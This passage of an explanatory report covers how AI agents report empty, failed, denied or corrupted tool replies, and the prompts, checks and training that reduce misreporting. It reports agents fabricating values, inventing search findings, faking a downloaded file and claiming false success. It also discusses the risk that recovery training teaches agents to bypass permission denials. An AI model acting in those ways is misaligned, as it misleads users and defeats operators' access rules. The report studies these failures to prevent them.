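An expired login counts as a failure, and the agent may renew the login if it already has the means. Before repeating a call that changes something, the agent should check whether the first attempt took effect. A refusal because the policy service was down counts as denied. The agent may ask again once the service is working, but it may not try to bypass the refusal.

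The outcome and the cause are in separate fields because an agent often knows that a call failed without knowing why. "Cause unknown" is therefore a valid entry, and an agent that must always supply a cause will sometimes make one up. If the agent must also record which tool, document or person stated the cause, a reviewer can see when the agent inferred a policy that no source stated.

A cause with a source may still be wrong. A 403 from the complaints database is good evidence of a denial because that database enforces the rule. An instruction in a retrieved document not to read complaints is much weaker evidence, since anyone could have written it.

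Ordinary software should fill in the call and the reply, because it can copy them exactly and the model might get them wrong. In *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, Zhang (2026) also recommends keeping such records where the agent can't change them, because other people can get an agent to delete its own traces.

Software and people also need different information from the record. *The MCP Failure Gap* and its companion post, *MCP Error Actionability* (2026), present Mehan's case for separate fields, which concludes, "Do not ask one error string to serve both software and people." In a test of error recovery, Llama 3.2 chose the right action in 42 of 105 cases when given a standardised result and in all 105 when the text named the action. A still smaller model improved only from 6 to 30. Both models are far weaker than those in most current agents, but the result suggests that an error message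 should state the right next step when the tool can identify it.

### The record applied to open complaints

At 10:15, a user asks whether a customer has any open complaints, and the agent searches the complaints database for that customer's complaints with the status "open". All four cases below share this question and source.

| Case | Observed reply | Outcome | Evidence | Who stated the cause |
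|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine negative | `{"status": 200, "data": []}` | Verified absent | The documentation says that the database holds all complaints and that this account may read them all. The same search found another customer's complaint, open since last month. | No fault or refusal to explain |
| Omission failure | `{"status": 504, "error": "no response from complaints service"}` | Failed | The error code | The gateway reported that no response came. Why none came is unknown. |
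| Silent corruption | `{"status": 200, "data": []}` | Content suspect | The same search missed the other customer's complaint | Cause unknown |
| Denial | `{"status": 403, "error": "this role may not read complaints"}` | Denied | The error code and message | The complaints database |

These are the reports the agent could give, and what it may do afterwards.

| Case | Report to the user | Next step |
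|---|---|---|
| Genuine negative | "This customer had no open complaints on record at 10:15 today." | None needed |
| Omission failure | "The complaints service didn't respond, so I don't know whether this customer has any open complaints." | Try again a few times, then suggest a later attempt or tell whoever runs the service |
| Silent corruption | "The search found no complaints, but it also missed one that I know is open, so I can't rely on it." | Retrieve all the customer's complaints without the status filter, if permitted, and report the fault |
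| Denial | "The complaints database refused my request because my role may not read complaints, so I can't tell you whether there are any." | Offer to ask an administrator for access, and make no other attempt to get the complaints |

The genuine negative and the silent corruption produce identical replies, and the agent can tell them apart only by running the control search. Until it does, it should record both as "not found, coverage unknown". If it has to report before then, it could say "I found no open complaints, but I haven't confirmed that the search would show them all."

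The same outcome applies if the control succeeds but the agent doesn't know whether its account may read every complaint. The agent can't tell whether there is no matching complaint or the database is leaving out records the account isn't allowed to read. It should not enter "denied", because no system has reported a refusal. Even "verified absent" is not certain, because the documentation may be wrong and a control can miss some faults.

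### What a record cannot repair

The coverage field is often the hardest to fill in. Zhang argues that a better model may misread fewer replies, but no model can supply a fact about completeness that the tool left out. The paper is an argument and a research agenda with no experiment, but this point follows from what the agent receives. If a tool sends the same 100 records whether or not others exist, the agent cannot tell from the reply whether there are more.

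In Zhang's example, an agent searches a database for bank accounts connected to a particular account. The tool returns 100 accounts and reports that there are 343 in all. Zhang accepts a claim only if it holds for every full result consistent with what the tool reported. By this test, the agent can claim that there are 343 accounts, but not that there are 100 or that none is in Ohio. Even if none of the 100 returned accounts is in Ohio, some of the other 243 might be. If the agent counts 12 accounts of some kind among the 100, the true number is between 12 and 255 (12 + 243).

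Without the total of 343, the agent could say only that there are at least 12 such accounts. An honest record would then read "coverage unknown", which prevents a false claim but does not answer the user's question. Only the tool's developers can do better, by making the tool report whether it cut the results short, how many there were in total, and when it read the data. A database can usually detect whether a limit cut off its results, so reporting this takes little extra work. Finding an exact total can take much more, because the database may have to keep searching after it has found enough records to fill the page. Zhang notes that producing the evidence for a result can take as much work as the query itself.

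Even a complete search of the database shows only what the database contains. If a customer complained by phone and nobody entered the complaint, no record of the tool call will show it. A database that starts in 2024 will also return nothing for a complaint from 2023, and Zhang warns that "no matching events" is easy to confuse with "outside coverage".

Negative results are also hard to keep up to date because they contain no records to monitor. If a program flags a saved answer as out of date only when someone changes a record in it, a new complaint will never trigger the flag for "this customer has no open complaints." The software has to save the search and flag the answer when anyone adds or reopens a complaint for that customer. If it can't, the agent should search again before relying on an old negative result.

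### Longer reports and lost qualifiers

The agent can write the full seven-field record to a log and give the user a sentence or two. It may make dozens of tool calls for one question, and a full record after each would be tiresome to read. The user does need any qualifier that could change what they do. For example, someone about to delete the customer's records needs to know that the search may have been incomplete.

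An agent could also add "this may be incomplete" to every answer. It would seldom say anything false, but users could not tell which answers to trust. Zhang suggests measuring together how many requests a system answers, how many of its answers are backed by a valid check, and how many make unsupported claims. A system that marks every answer as unchecked would score perfectly on the first and third measures but zero on the second.

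Qualifiers are most likely to be lost when one agent summarises another's work. A search agent might write "no open complaints among those this account may read". A second agent shortens this to "no open complaints found", and a third tells the user "the customer has no open complaints". Each edit looks harmless, but the user ends up with a claim that nobody checked. It is unclear how often this happens, but the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied did not check one another's claims, so they would be unlikely to catch the error.

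A partial remedy is to pass the record along as data and write the sentence the user will read from it at the end. Zhang similarly proposes that software carry the conditions on a result through every later step, so that a count from an incomplete page is still marked as incomplete after two more calculations. A later agent could then change "not found, coverage unknown" to "verified absent" only by adding new evidence.

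Agents also need a rule for combining records. If the question is whether a complaint exists anywhere, one reliable "found" is enough to answer yes, even if every other search failed. To answer no, the agent needs "verified absent" from every place a complaint could be. Suppose complaints could be in either the sales database or the legal database, and the agent verifies that the sales database has none but is denied access to the legal database. It should report both results to the user instead of answering "no complaints".

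## Prompts, checks and tool messages that help

Most people who deploy an agent cannot retrain its model, but they can change its instructions, the messages its tools return and the software that checks its answers. Which changes help depends largely on whether the model can detect the fault in a tool's reply. If a tool returns `[REDACTED]` in place of a bank balance, the reply already shows that the balance was withheld, and the model may only lack a good way to report the problem. But if a tool returns half of a sales table with no sign that it is incomplete, an instruction to be careful will not supply the missing half.

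### Giving the agent a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues, whose agents misreported many unusable tool replies, tried adding an instruction to write one of two lines before every answer:

`retrieval_status: OK`

`retrieval_status: FAILED`

The agent had to write FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value, and the instruction listed examples such as errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. A test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same 688 questions, compared this instruction with two ways of telling the model to verify the reply.

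| Change to the prompt | Misreported |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Add an instruction to verify the reply | 6.54% |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the tool's value with one to verify it | 4.51% |
| Add the status line | 0.87% |

With the status line, 92 answers improved and one got worse. Sethi and colleagues think it works better than the verification prompts because it names a failure state. The model can write FAILED, while the verification prompts require it to answer and offer no approved alternative. This explanation is plausible, but the status line also makes the model commit itself before it answers, and the list of examples may help too.

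The same instruction reduced misreporting when added to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, misreporting fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on subject areas the researchers had not used when choosing the wording. It fell from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents.

Every tool reply in these tests was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't measure how often the instruction leads an agent to reject a good reply. Anyone who adopts the instruction should also test it with working tools.

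An operator's software can read the status line without using a model. More than 99.6% of answers containing the word FAILED were honest failure reports. When the agent left the line out despite being told to include it, 46% to 49% of its answers were fabrications, so a missing line is a good reason to hold an answer back.

The line does not separate a fault from a denial, because FAILED covers both a timeout and a redacted value. The user learns that there is no answer, but not whether to try again later or ask for permission. The line also works badly for the complaints query, because the instruction counts every empty result as a failure. An agent that followed the instruction would write FAILED for a customer who had no complaints. An operator could replace the two values with the six outcomes in the previous section's record, although models may choose less reliably among six options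 than between two.

### A search tool that reports finding nothing

Many search engines never return an empty list, because they rank passages by how well they match the query and return the best few, however poor the match. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what agents do if the tool instead reports that it found nothing.

The researchers used 557 questions about public facts and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent answered every question twice, once with the full index and once without the articles that contained the answer. In the second case, the agent should abstain by answering "unknown". The researchers call the tool's new messages refusals, but the messages are not denials because they don't enforce a rule.

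The table shows how often three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) abstained, on average, when the answer was missing from the index.

| What the search tool returned | Abstained |
|---|---|
| The usual passages, all irrelevant | 24.4% |
| The same passages, after a warning of low confidence | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code `NULL_RESULT` | 79.5% |
| The code, and an explanation that the index might lack the information | 83.7% |
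| The code and explanation, and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

On average, the explanation reduced wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The warning did little, probably because the irrelevant passages were still there to copy from. The explanation had a weaker effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. On one of the two sets of questions, it raised that model's abstention rate only from 15.6% to 34.2%, and adding the advice raised it to 69.6%.

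Putting the advice in the system prompt was much less effective for these three models. An instruction to answer "unknown" when there was no supporting evidence raised abstention to only 32.3%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently, usually answering from memory. The explanation raised their abstention rate from 1.4% to 3.2%, and the system-prompt sentence raised it to 17.3%. With the explanation, they were right 39% of the time and wrong about 43%, although the scoring matched exact words and may have marked some right answers wrong.

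Search-R1, an open model trained to use search, almost never abstained. When a message said that a search had found nothing, the model kept searching and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers, its written reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four such messages in a row, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius."

### When an answer from memory is acceptable

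Search-R1 misreported its source, which is worse than answering from memory. Someone who wants to know who wrote a novel may well prefer "the search found nothing, but I remember the author as X" to "unknown". Such an answer seems acceptable if the fact is public and unlikely to have changed, the user hasn't asked for a sourced answer, and the agent says that the search did not supply it. The last condition matters because the user would otherwise assume that a source supports the answer, and the two Claude models were wrong slightly more often than right.

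The basic prompt did not forbid answering from memory, so the Claude models were not necessarily disobeying it when they did so. They still seldom abstained when a sentence added to the system prompt forbade it. Right answers got the same credit whether or not the agent said where they came from, so the results don't show how often the models disclosed their source.

None of this helps the complaints agent. The model has no memory of a customer's current complaints, so it would be fabricating anything it supplied in place of a missing reply.

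### Why search tools miss their own failures

In the main tests, the search tool reported every missing answer, because the researchers had removed the articles themselves. They call this perfect detector an oracle. A real tool has to infer from its search results whether an answer is missing, and it can be wrong.

Chandradevan and colleagues first tried a small statistical model based only on how well the returned passages matched the query. They set it to raise a false alarm on at most about 5% of the questions that the index could answer. With Qwen3-8B, it caught 16% of the missing answers in one set of questions and 37% in the other. A language model that read the passages caught 61% and 71%, but it also raised false alarms on 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

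The difficulty probably arises because a match score measures resemblance. After someone removes an article about a film, the index still has passages about its director and cast, which share many words with the query. A stricter detector catches more misses but also discards good results, so an agent that follows the tool may fail to answer questions it could have answered. With the stricter language-model detector, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on one set of answerable questions fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

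### Error messages the agent can act on

Even when a tool can detect a failed call, its developer has to decide what the error message should say. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. A next step was suggested in 949 of them, and half of those suggestions suited only some callers. Nearly all the suggestions for login problems involved a terminal command, a settings change or a web page. An agent that can only call the server's tools can't follow such advice, though a programmer can.

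Xu and Wu then gave five OpenAI models tasks in which the agent's login had expired. The agent had a login tool and had used its credentials earlier in the conversation, so it could log in again. All the tool messages stated the cause and differed only in the step they suggested.

| Suggested step | Tasks recovered, five models | Tasks recovered, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Run a terminal command | 45% | 6% |
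| None | 82% | 75% |
| Call the login tool | 84% | 75% |

One unhelpful sentence eliminated nearly all recoveries by GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the test. It usually left the user to fix the problem, even though it had a login tool. Older models more often ignored the sentence's command and logged in. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models give more weight to written instructions, which fits how OpenAI and Anthropic describe them.

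Agent developers can't rewrite other companies' error messages, but they can filter them. When Xu and Wu used a small model to delete the suggested steps from the messages before the agent read them, recovery rose from 45% to 82%. This works for expired logins because knowing the cause is enough to identify the repair.

It would not work for rate limits, where a service rejects calls that arrive too quickly. Agents recovered in 6% of tasks after the message "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when the message also named the call to repeat. They recovered in 59% after the bare message "Operation failed.", presumably because agents that didn't know about the limit simply tried again. But the test did not enforce any wait, so an immediate retry always worked, whereas a real service might reject it. A good message would state how long to wait, and the software around the model could do the waiting.

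Agents also shouldn't try to recover from a deliberate refusal. In another set of tasks, the service denied permission until the agent logged in again. Agents that were told only the cause of the denial stopped every time and scored 0%, while naming the login tool raised the score to 53%. Stopping would have been right if the denial had been a real prohibition. A tool should therefore suggest logging in only if that would legitimately restore access. If a rule forbids the request, the message should include that fact and who can grant an exception.

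### Instructions to check the result

Kraishan added a line to the system prompt asking the agent to check, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. Unlike the status line, this made no real difference. With two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent treated 60.6% of plausible wrong values as a problem without the added line and 59.6% with it.

The two findings are compatible if prompts help mainly when the fault is visible in the reply. Sethi and colleagues used visibly damaged replies, such as `#Zx!!` where a balance should be, while Kraishan used replies with the right format but a wrong value. An agent that doesn't know how much fuel is in a car can't tell that the figure is 40% too high, however often it checks.

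The best evidence for this explanation comes from Kaynar and colleagues, who used the same prompt against many kinds of fault. In it, they told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. The table shows how often the agents fabricated an answer.

| Fault | Without the honesty prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
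| Truncated data | 38% | 40% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 13.7% |

The prompt reduced fabrication after visible errors but not when data was truncated. An instruction to be honest gives an agent no reason to stop if it believes it has all the rows. The share of correct answers fell only slightly with the prompt, from 45.6% to 44.9%.

Visibility explains only part of the result. Some of Kraishan's wrong values conflicted with information elsewhere in the task, so a more careful agent could have caught them. Kraishan points out that a short warning helped in the earlier broken-calculator experiment. Those models had one output to judge and could redo the sum, while Kraishan's agents had to notice a problem partway through a longer plan.

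Written reasoning seems to help with partly hidden faults more than an instruction to check does, because it gives the agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete. When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning, fabrication rose from 16% to 28% on malformed output, and it also rose on truncated data. Operators who suppress written reasoning to save money will probably see more of these errors.

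### Checking the answer against the tool's replies

Software can check an answer after the agent has written it. Kaynar and colleagues first tried asking a model whether the answer was fabricated, but this check rejected 39 correct answers and only 46 wrong ones. They then built a checker that relies mostly on ordinary code.

In the new design, a supervising model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews the agent's work after each step once an error has appeared, and can suggest a correction. The final answer then goes through up to four stages:

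1. Code picks out the main values in the answer and searches for them in the tools' replies. If none of them appears anywhere, the checker rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the checker asks the agent to restate its result.
3. If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent received and rejects an answer that doesn't match. This runs before any rejection at the first stage, because a correct total may not appear in any reply.
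4. A model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent may revise and resubmit its answer once, so a correct answer rejected by mistake can still be accepted.

The checker reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without its fourth stage, it reduced fabrication only to 13.4%. The gains were uneven, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer fabricated answers but also fewer correct ones. The supervision also takes many extra model calls, an average of 6.4 for a run of about 11 steps.

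On truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the fourth stage it was 40.7%. For the sales table that arrived with half its rows missing, the third stage would add up the same rows, get the same wrong total of $32,000 and accept the answer. The supervising model would probably not intervene, because it is triggered by an error message and truncation produces none. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data. The checker can't determine whether the tools' replies are complete, only whether an answer follows from them.

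### Finding faults that the reply does not show

A fault that leaves no trace in the reply can still show up when software compares the reply with something else. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, use simple arithmetic. After a query that counts records, their software sends two more queries and tests whether the counts add up. For complaints, the test would be

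N(open) + N(not open) = N(all)

Suppose a customer has ten complaints, two open and eight closed, and the software queries the database for the number of open complaints, closed complaints and all complaints. If the database ignores the status filter, all three queries return 10. The open and closed counts then add up to 20 instead of 10, so the software can detect that the database did not run the queries as requested.

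Dip and colleagues injected faults of this kind and tested several ways of using the result with seven openly available models.

| What the software or prompt did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Allowed the agent to say that it could not determine the count, with no arithmetic check | 73.3% |
| Ran the check and warned the agent | 70.1% |
| Ran the check, warned the agent and allowed it to say that it could not determine the count | 18.2% |
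| Ran the check and withheld the count | 1.7% |

Agents usually reported the number even after a warning that it was wrong. They needed both evidence of the fault and permission not to answer, and either one alone had almost no effect. This supports Sethi and colleagues' account of the status line, since their replies already contained the evidence and the line supplied the permission. Even with both, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the number worked for all seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, reported a wrong count in 89.4% of the faulty runs when there was no check and in none when the software withheld the count.

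With this approach, correct answers in the faulty runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agent mostly said it could not determine the count. Accuracy on tasks without a fault stayed at 84.9%.

The arithmetic test also misses any self-consistent mistake. If "open" in the database means "opened today", the complaints opened today and those not opened today still add up to the total, and the test passes. A positive control would catch that mistake. The test would also pass if an access rule hid the same records from all three queries. On six types of fault that Dip and colleagues devised after finishing the design, the test reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

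Warnings can work better when they list other tools the agent could use. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that learns rules from normal results, such as that a price is always positive. If a result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result in place and adds a note that names the problem and lists alternative tools. Across four models, task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. When the researchers removed the list of tools, the gain disappeared, while extra detail about the problem made no detectable difference. On faults modelled on real incidents, the learned rules caught 25 of 30 that affected structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text.

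A checksum is an older and simpler defence. The sender calculates a short number from the content and sends both, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the numbers differ, the content has changed on the way. A checksum over the whole sales table would reveal that a gateway had later dropped half of the rows, but not that the database had selected the wrong rows, because the database would calculate the checksum from those wrong rows. A program has to do the receiver's check, since a language model can't reliably calculate a checksum by reading the content.

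### Independent sources and voting

If an agent can't trust a single source, it can ask several and take the majority answer. The number it needs depends on how the sources can fail. Let *f* be the largest number of faulty sources it must tolerate.

If the sources report directly to one reliable program, 2*f* + 1 sources are enough to outvote *f* faulty ones. With one faulty source, that means three in total, so the two good ones outvote the bad one. If the sources must instead reach agreement by exchanging messages, and a faulty one may tell different things to different partners, the group needs 3*f* + 1 sources. This is the threshold in the Byzantine generals problem, where a group needs at least four generals to tolerate one traitor.

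*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies the first threshold to language models that vote on each step of a task. It justifies this by treating a model's wrong answers as crash faults. In Cristian's terms this is a mistake, because a crashed server gives no answer. However, a majority vote can still handle wrong values if the votes are counted reliably.

The more serious problem is assuming that sources err independently. Suppose each of three sources is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together only about 0.7% of the time. If all three copy the same database, they are all wrong whenever it is, so the rate stays at 5%. Patel and colleagues assume both that errors are independent and that models which err do not converge on the same wrong answer.

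Tool faults often break these assumptions. Three models that read the same truncated sales table will all report $32,000, so their vote will be unanimous. Repeating a query doesn't create a new source. When Dip and colleagues sent every call twice, wrong answers stayed at 74.4%. For the complaints query, a paper file or the customer's own account would be more useful than a second copy of the database, if the agent is allowed to consult it.

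An agent should never use a vote to decide whether access is permitted. If two copies of the database return a confidential complaint and the third refuses, the refusal may come from the only copy with up-to-date rules. The agent should stop and report the disagreement.

### Why model judges miss false success

Many operators use another language model to review what their agents did. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested these reviewers on false success, where an agent says it has completed a task but the system's records show that it hasn't. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

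Advani scored the judges with AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In customer-service tasks, none of five judging models exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, even when Advani gave them the full task specification. The judges relied heavily on tone, rating agents as more successful when they closed with confident language, whether or not they had succeeded, and as less successful when they admitted failure.

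A second set of tasks had no closing messages, only lists of the agents' calls. The best judge reached 0.54 on these tasks. The judges seemed to take a longer and more complicated list as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

Simple classifiers based on word and call patterns could find the evidence, scoring 0.83 on the first set of tasks and 0.95 on the second. On the customer-service tasks, they caught 72% of the false successes by flagging one run in ten for human review, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the flagged runs were false alarms, and a classifier trained on airline tasks did much worse on retail ones. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

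Where mistakes have serious consequences, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claim directly with the state of the system. For the refund, that means querying the payment record. Such evidence also makes model judges more useful. In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, a judge that could block answers left 70.8% of them wrong when it saw only the agent's work, and 6.1% when it also saw the results of the arithmetic check.

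Operators can write such checks only for failures they have thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviewed eight weeks of incidents in a working agent system with thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. These prevented no new kinds of silent failure, although they stopped 87% from happening again. A person reading the output was the best detector of new kinds, so it is worth having someone regularly read a sample of an agent's answers and write a check for each failure they find.

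## Training agents to separate the causes

Prompts and checks leave the model itself unchanged, but a developer who can train the model can also change how it tends to respond when a tool returns nothing useful. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual way of scoring rewards guessing, so training makes the model more likely to guess.

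### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which always scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth can give partial credit, though perhaps less than it gives a fair answer that contains something false.

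A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a reward when the search fails. Search-R1 almost never abstained when its searches found nothing. It was trained with a reward for exactly matching the right answer, and Chandradevan and colleagues note that answering "unknown" never earned that reward.

Rewards can also encourage faked work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* describes an agent that makes up the content of a file it was supposed to download, saves the fake file and reports success. A program that checked only whether the file existed would give the agent full marks.

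Kalai and colleagues propose charging for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and abstaining earns 0. An agent with probability *p* of being right can expect a score of

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1, the agent should answer if it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. (The list in the paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but the paper's own formula gives 3.)

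They also recommend stating the threshold in the instructions so that the model can adjust to it. A guess that is 70% likely to be right may be welcome in a quiz but unacceptable in a hospital, so no single level of caution suits both.

### The rule applied to an empty reply

The same rule can score an agent that must name the cause of an empty list. The table uses a penalty of 3 and the illustrative probabilities from the earlier section on what an empty reply can prove.

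| What the agent reports | Expected score if the tool announces most denials | Expected score if the tool hides every denial |
|---|---|---|
| There are no complaints | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| A rule forbids access | −2.97 | −2.53 |
| Cause unknown | 0 | 0 |

With the first tool, the agent is 79.5% confident of a genuine negative, just above the threshold, so it should report one. With the second, its confidence is only 70.6%, so "cause unknown" is the better answer. Neither tool's result justifies asserting a prohibition. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the agent would do best to report "no complaints" with both tools, and even inventing a prohibition would score slightly higher on average than answering "cause unknown".

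Training with this rule would also give an agent a reason to test the search before explaining the result. If the agent first runs the positive control from the earlier example and then reports the most likely cause, its expected score rises from 0.18 to 0.89 with the first tool and from 0 to 0.46 with the second.

### Paying an agent to abstain

Training with a scoring rule doesn't always produce the behaviour that scores best under it. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. This is another form of the penalty rule, since answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds the reward for abstaining.

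With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the agent should therefore have abstained only when it was less than 5% confident. Instead, an agent with no prior search training abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. Without the reward for abstaining, the same kind of agent got 49.3% right. An untrained agent seldom completes a search successfully but earns a reward every time it abstains, so it probably stopped searching before it could learn that searching earned more.

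Zhang and colleagues avoided this collapse in two ways. First, they had the model study 5,000 examples of successful searching before reinforcement learning began. Second, they varied the payment by question. They measured how often a version of the model that never abstained got each question right, *p*, and set the payment for abstaining at

1 − p^γ

The exponent γ, called the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value encourages the agent to try. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time, so it should try. On a question it gets right one time in ten, the reward is 0.37, so it should abstain. The program also lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it when the agent abstains too little.

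These are the results for agents that began with the search examples, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Payment for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 for every question | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| 0.8 for every question | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Set for each question, with γ at 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Setting the reward separately for each question removed more than a third of the wrong answers and lowered right answers by 2.3 points. A fixed reward of 0.2 removed about as many wrong answers but lowered right answers by 6.4 points.

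Adding unanswerable questions to the training data without rewarding abstention gave inconsistent results. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the agent that had been trained on search examples abstained on 1.8% of the test questions, while the agent without that training abstained on 52.2%.

This training teaches an agent to admit that it lacks an answer, but not to explain why. The agent abstains the same way whatever the cause, with something like "not enough information". The reward for abstaining also depends on how hard the question usually is, rather than on what happened to the search. If the search tool broke on a question the model normally gets right nine times in ten, admitting this would bring a reward of only 0.02, so the agent would have almost no incentive to report the fault.

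### Teaching an agent which source to trust

*KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) sorts questions by whether the model can usually answer correctly without searching and whether the search returned useful evidence.

| | The search found useful evidence | The search did not |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually knows the answer | Combine memory and evidence | Answer from memory |
| The model usually doesn't know | Rely on the evidence | Say "I don't know" |

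A score at the end of an attempt shows whether the model did well, but not where its reasoning went wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore make a copy of the model and give it hints, including how reliable the model's memory is for the question, how good the search results are and which of the four responses is right. The copy writes out its reasoning using these hints, and the original learns to produce similar reasoning without them. The program also deducts points if the agent refuses a question it had enough information to answer.

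In one example, the question combined so many clues about a conductor, an opera and a Danish royal that it had no valid answer. The trained agent searched for each clue in turn, considered a candidate, decided the evidence was incomplete and answered "I don't know".

Feng and colleagues report an "unreliability rate", which is 100% minus both the agent's answer score and its refusal rate. Across nine sets of questions, the rate was 47.6% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 41.2% for one with 7 billion. With an earlier method that used the same four categories but scored only the outcome, the rates were 64.3% and 58.0%. But an agent that refused every question would have an unreliability rate of zero, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

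The method also doesn't account for why a search returned poor evidence. The complaints agent has no memory of a customer's current complaints, so only the bottom row of the table applies to it. If a fault had lost the complaints or a rule had hidden them, the agent would see an empty list and answer "I don't know" either way. Like FAILED on the status line, that answer is honest but doesn't separate the two causes.

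### Training agents to recover

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) taught agents how to continue after a tool fails. The researchers inserted failures, such as timeouts and damaged replies, into records of agents using tools, then had GPT-5 write what a competent agent would do next. Depending on the failure, the agent might try again, correct its request, switch tools, or stop and explain the problem. This produced more than 50,000 examples, about 80% of which contained a failure. The agents learned by imitating these examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

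When the trained agent detects an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the suggested repair. These are the results for Gemma, an open model with 12 billion parameters.

| Version of the agent | Failures it recovered from | Failures after which it falsely claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.75% | 71.0% |
| Trained, without the lookup | 61.4% | 34.9% |
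| Trained, with the lookup | 89.68% | 17.45% |

(The abstract gives the highest recovery rate as 89.86%.) Training accounts for a little over half of the improvement in recovery, and the lookup accounts for the rest. The agents also falsely claimed success much less often, as the last column shows, which suggests that they became more honest.

GPT-5 wrote the examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may partly reflect how closely an agent imitates GPT-5. The lookup also depends on the agent detecting an error, so it would not help if a tool returned half a sales table with a success status.

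### Whether recovery training could weaken respect for denials

An agent rewarded only for completing the task can earn that reward by getting around a denial, but not by stopping to report it. Kaynar and colleagues' scoring counted changing file permissions as a correct recovery, so using it as a training reward would teach agents to unlock files.

The PALADIN materials give conflicting advice on 403 errors. According to a short table, the agent should end the task, report that it lacks permission and not try again. A longer worked example groups 403 with two login errors and, if the refusal persists, suggests generating new credentials and checking for restrictions on the agent's network address. This is sensible for an expired login, but after a deliberate refusal, the agent could use new credentials to bypass the rule. PALADIN's overall recovery rate combines all types of error, so readers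 can't tell from it which advice the agents followed.

None of these studies tested whether recovery training makes agents more likely to bypass denials. An experiment could train two copies of a model on the same faults, and also train one of them on denials that it must respect. If the copy trained only on faults bypassed more denials in later tests, recovery training would need to include such denials.

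### What OpenAI has trained and tested

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), earlier models often made up results when a tool was unreliable. While training GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes, removed images and other important content from requests, and set coding tasks that were impossible without network access or certain hardware. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task.

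The table shows how often a judge classed the responses as deceptive, compared with the earlier model o3.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These improvements are large, but the two models differed in many other ways, so the new rewards may not explain all of the improvement. The tests also resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, a separate set of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share declined rose only from 44% to 53%, so the habit of admitting failure may have carried over only partly to other kinds of question.

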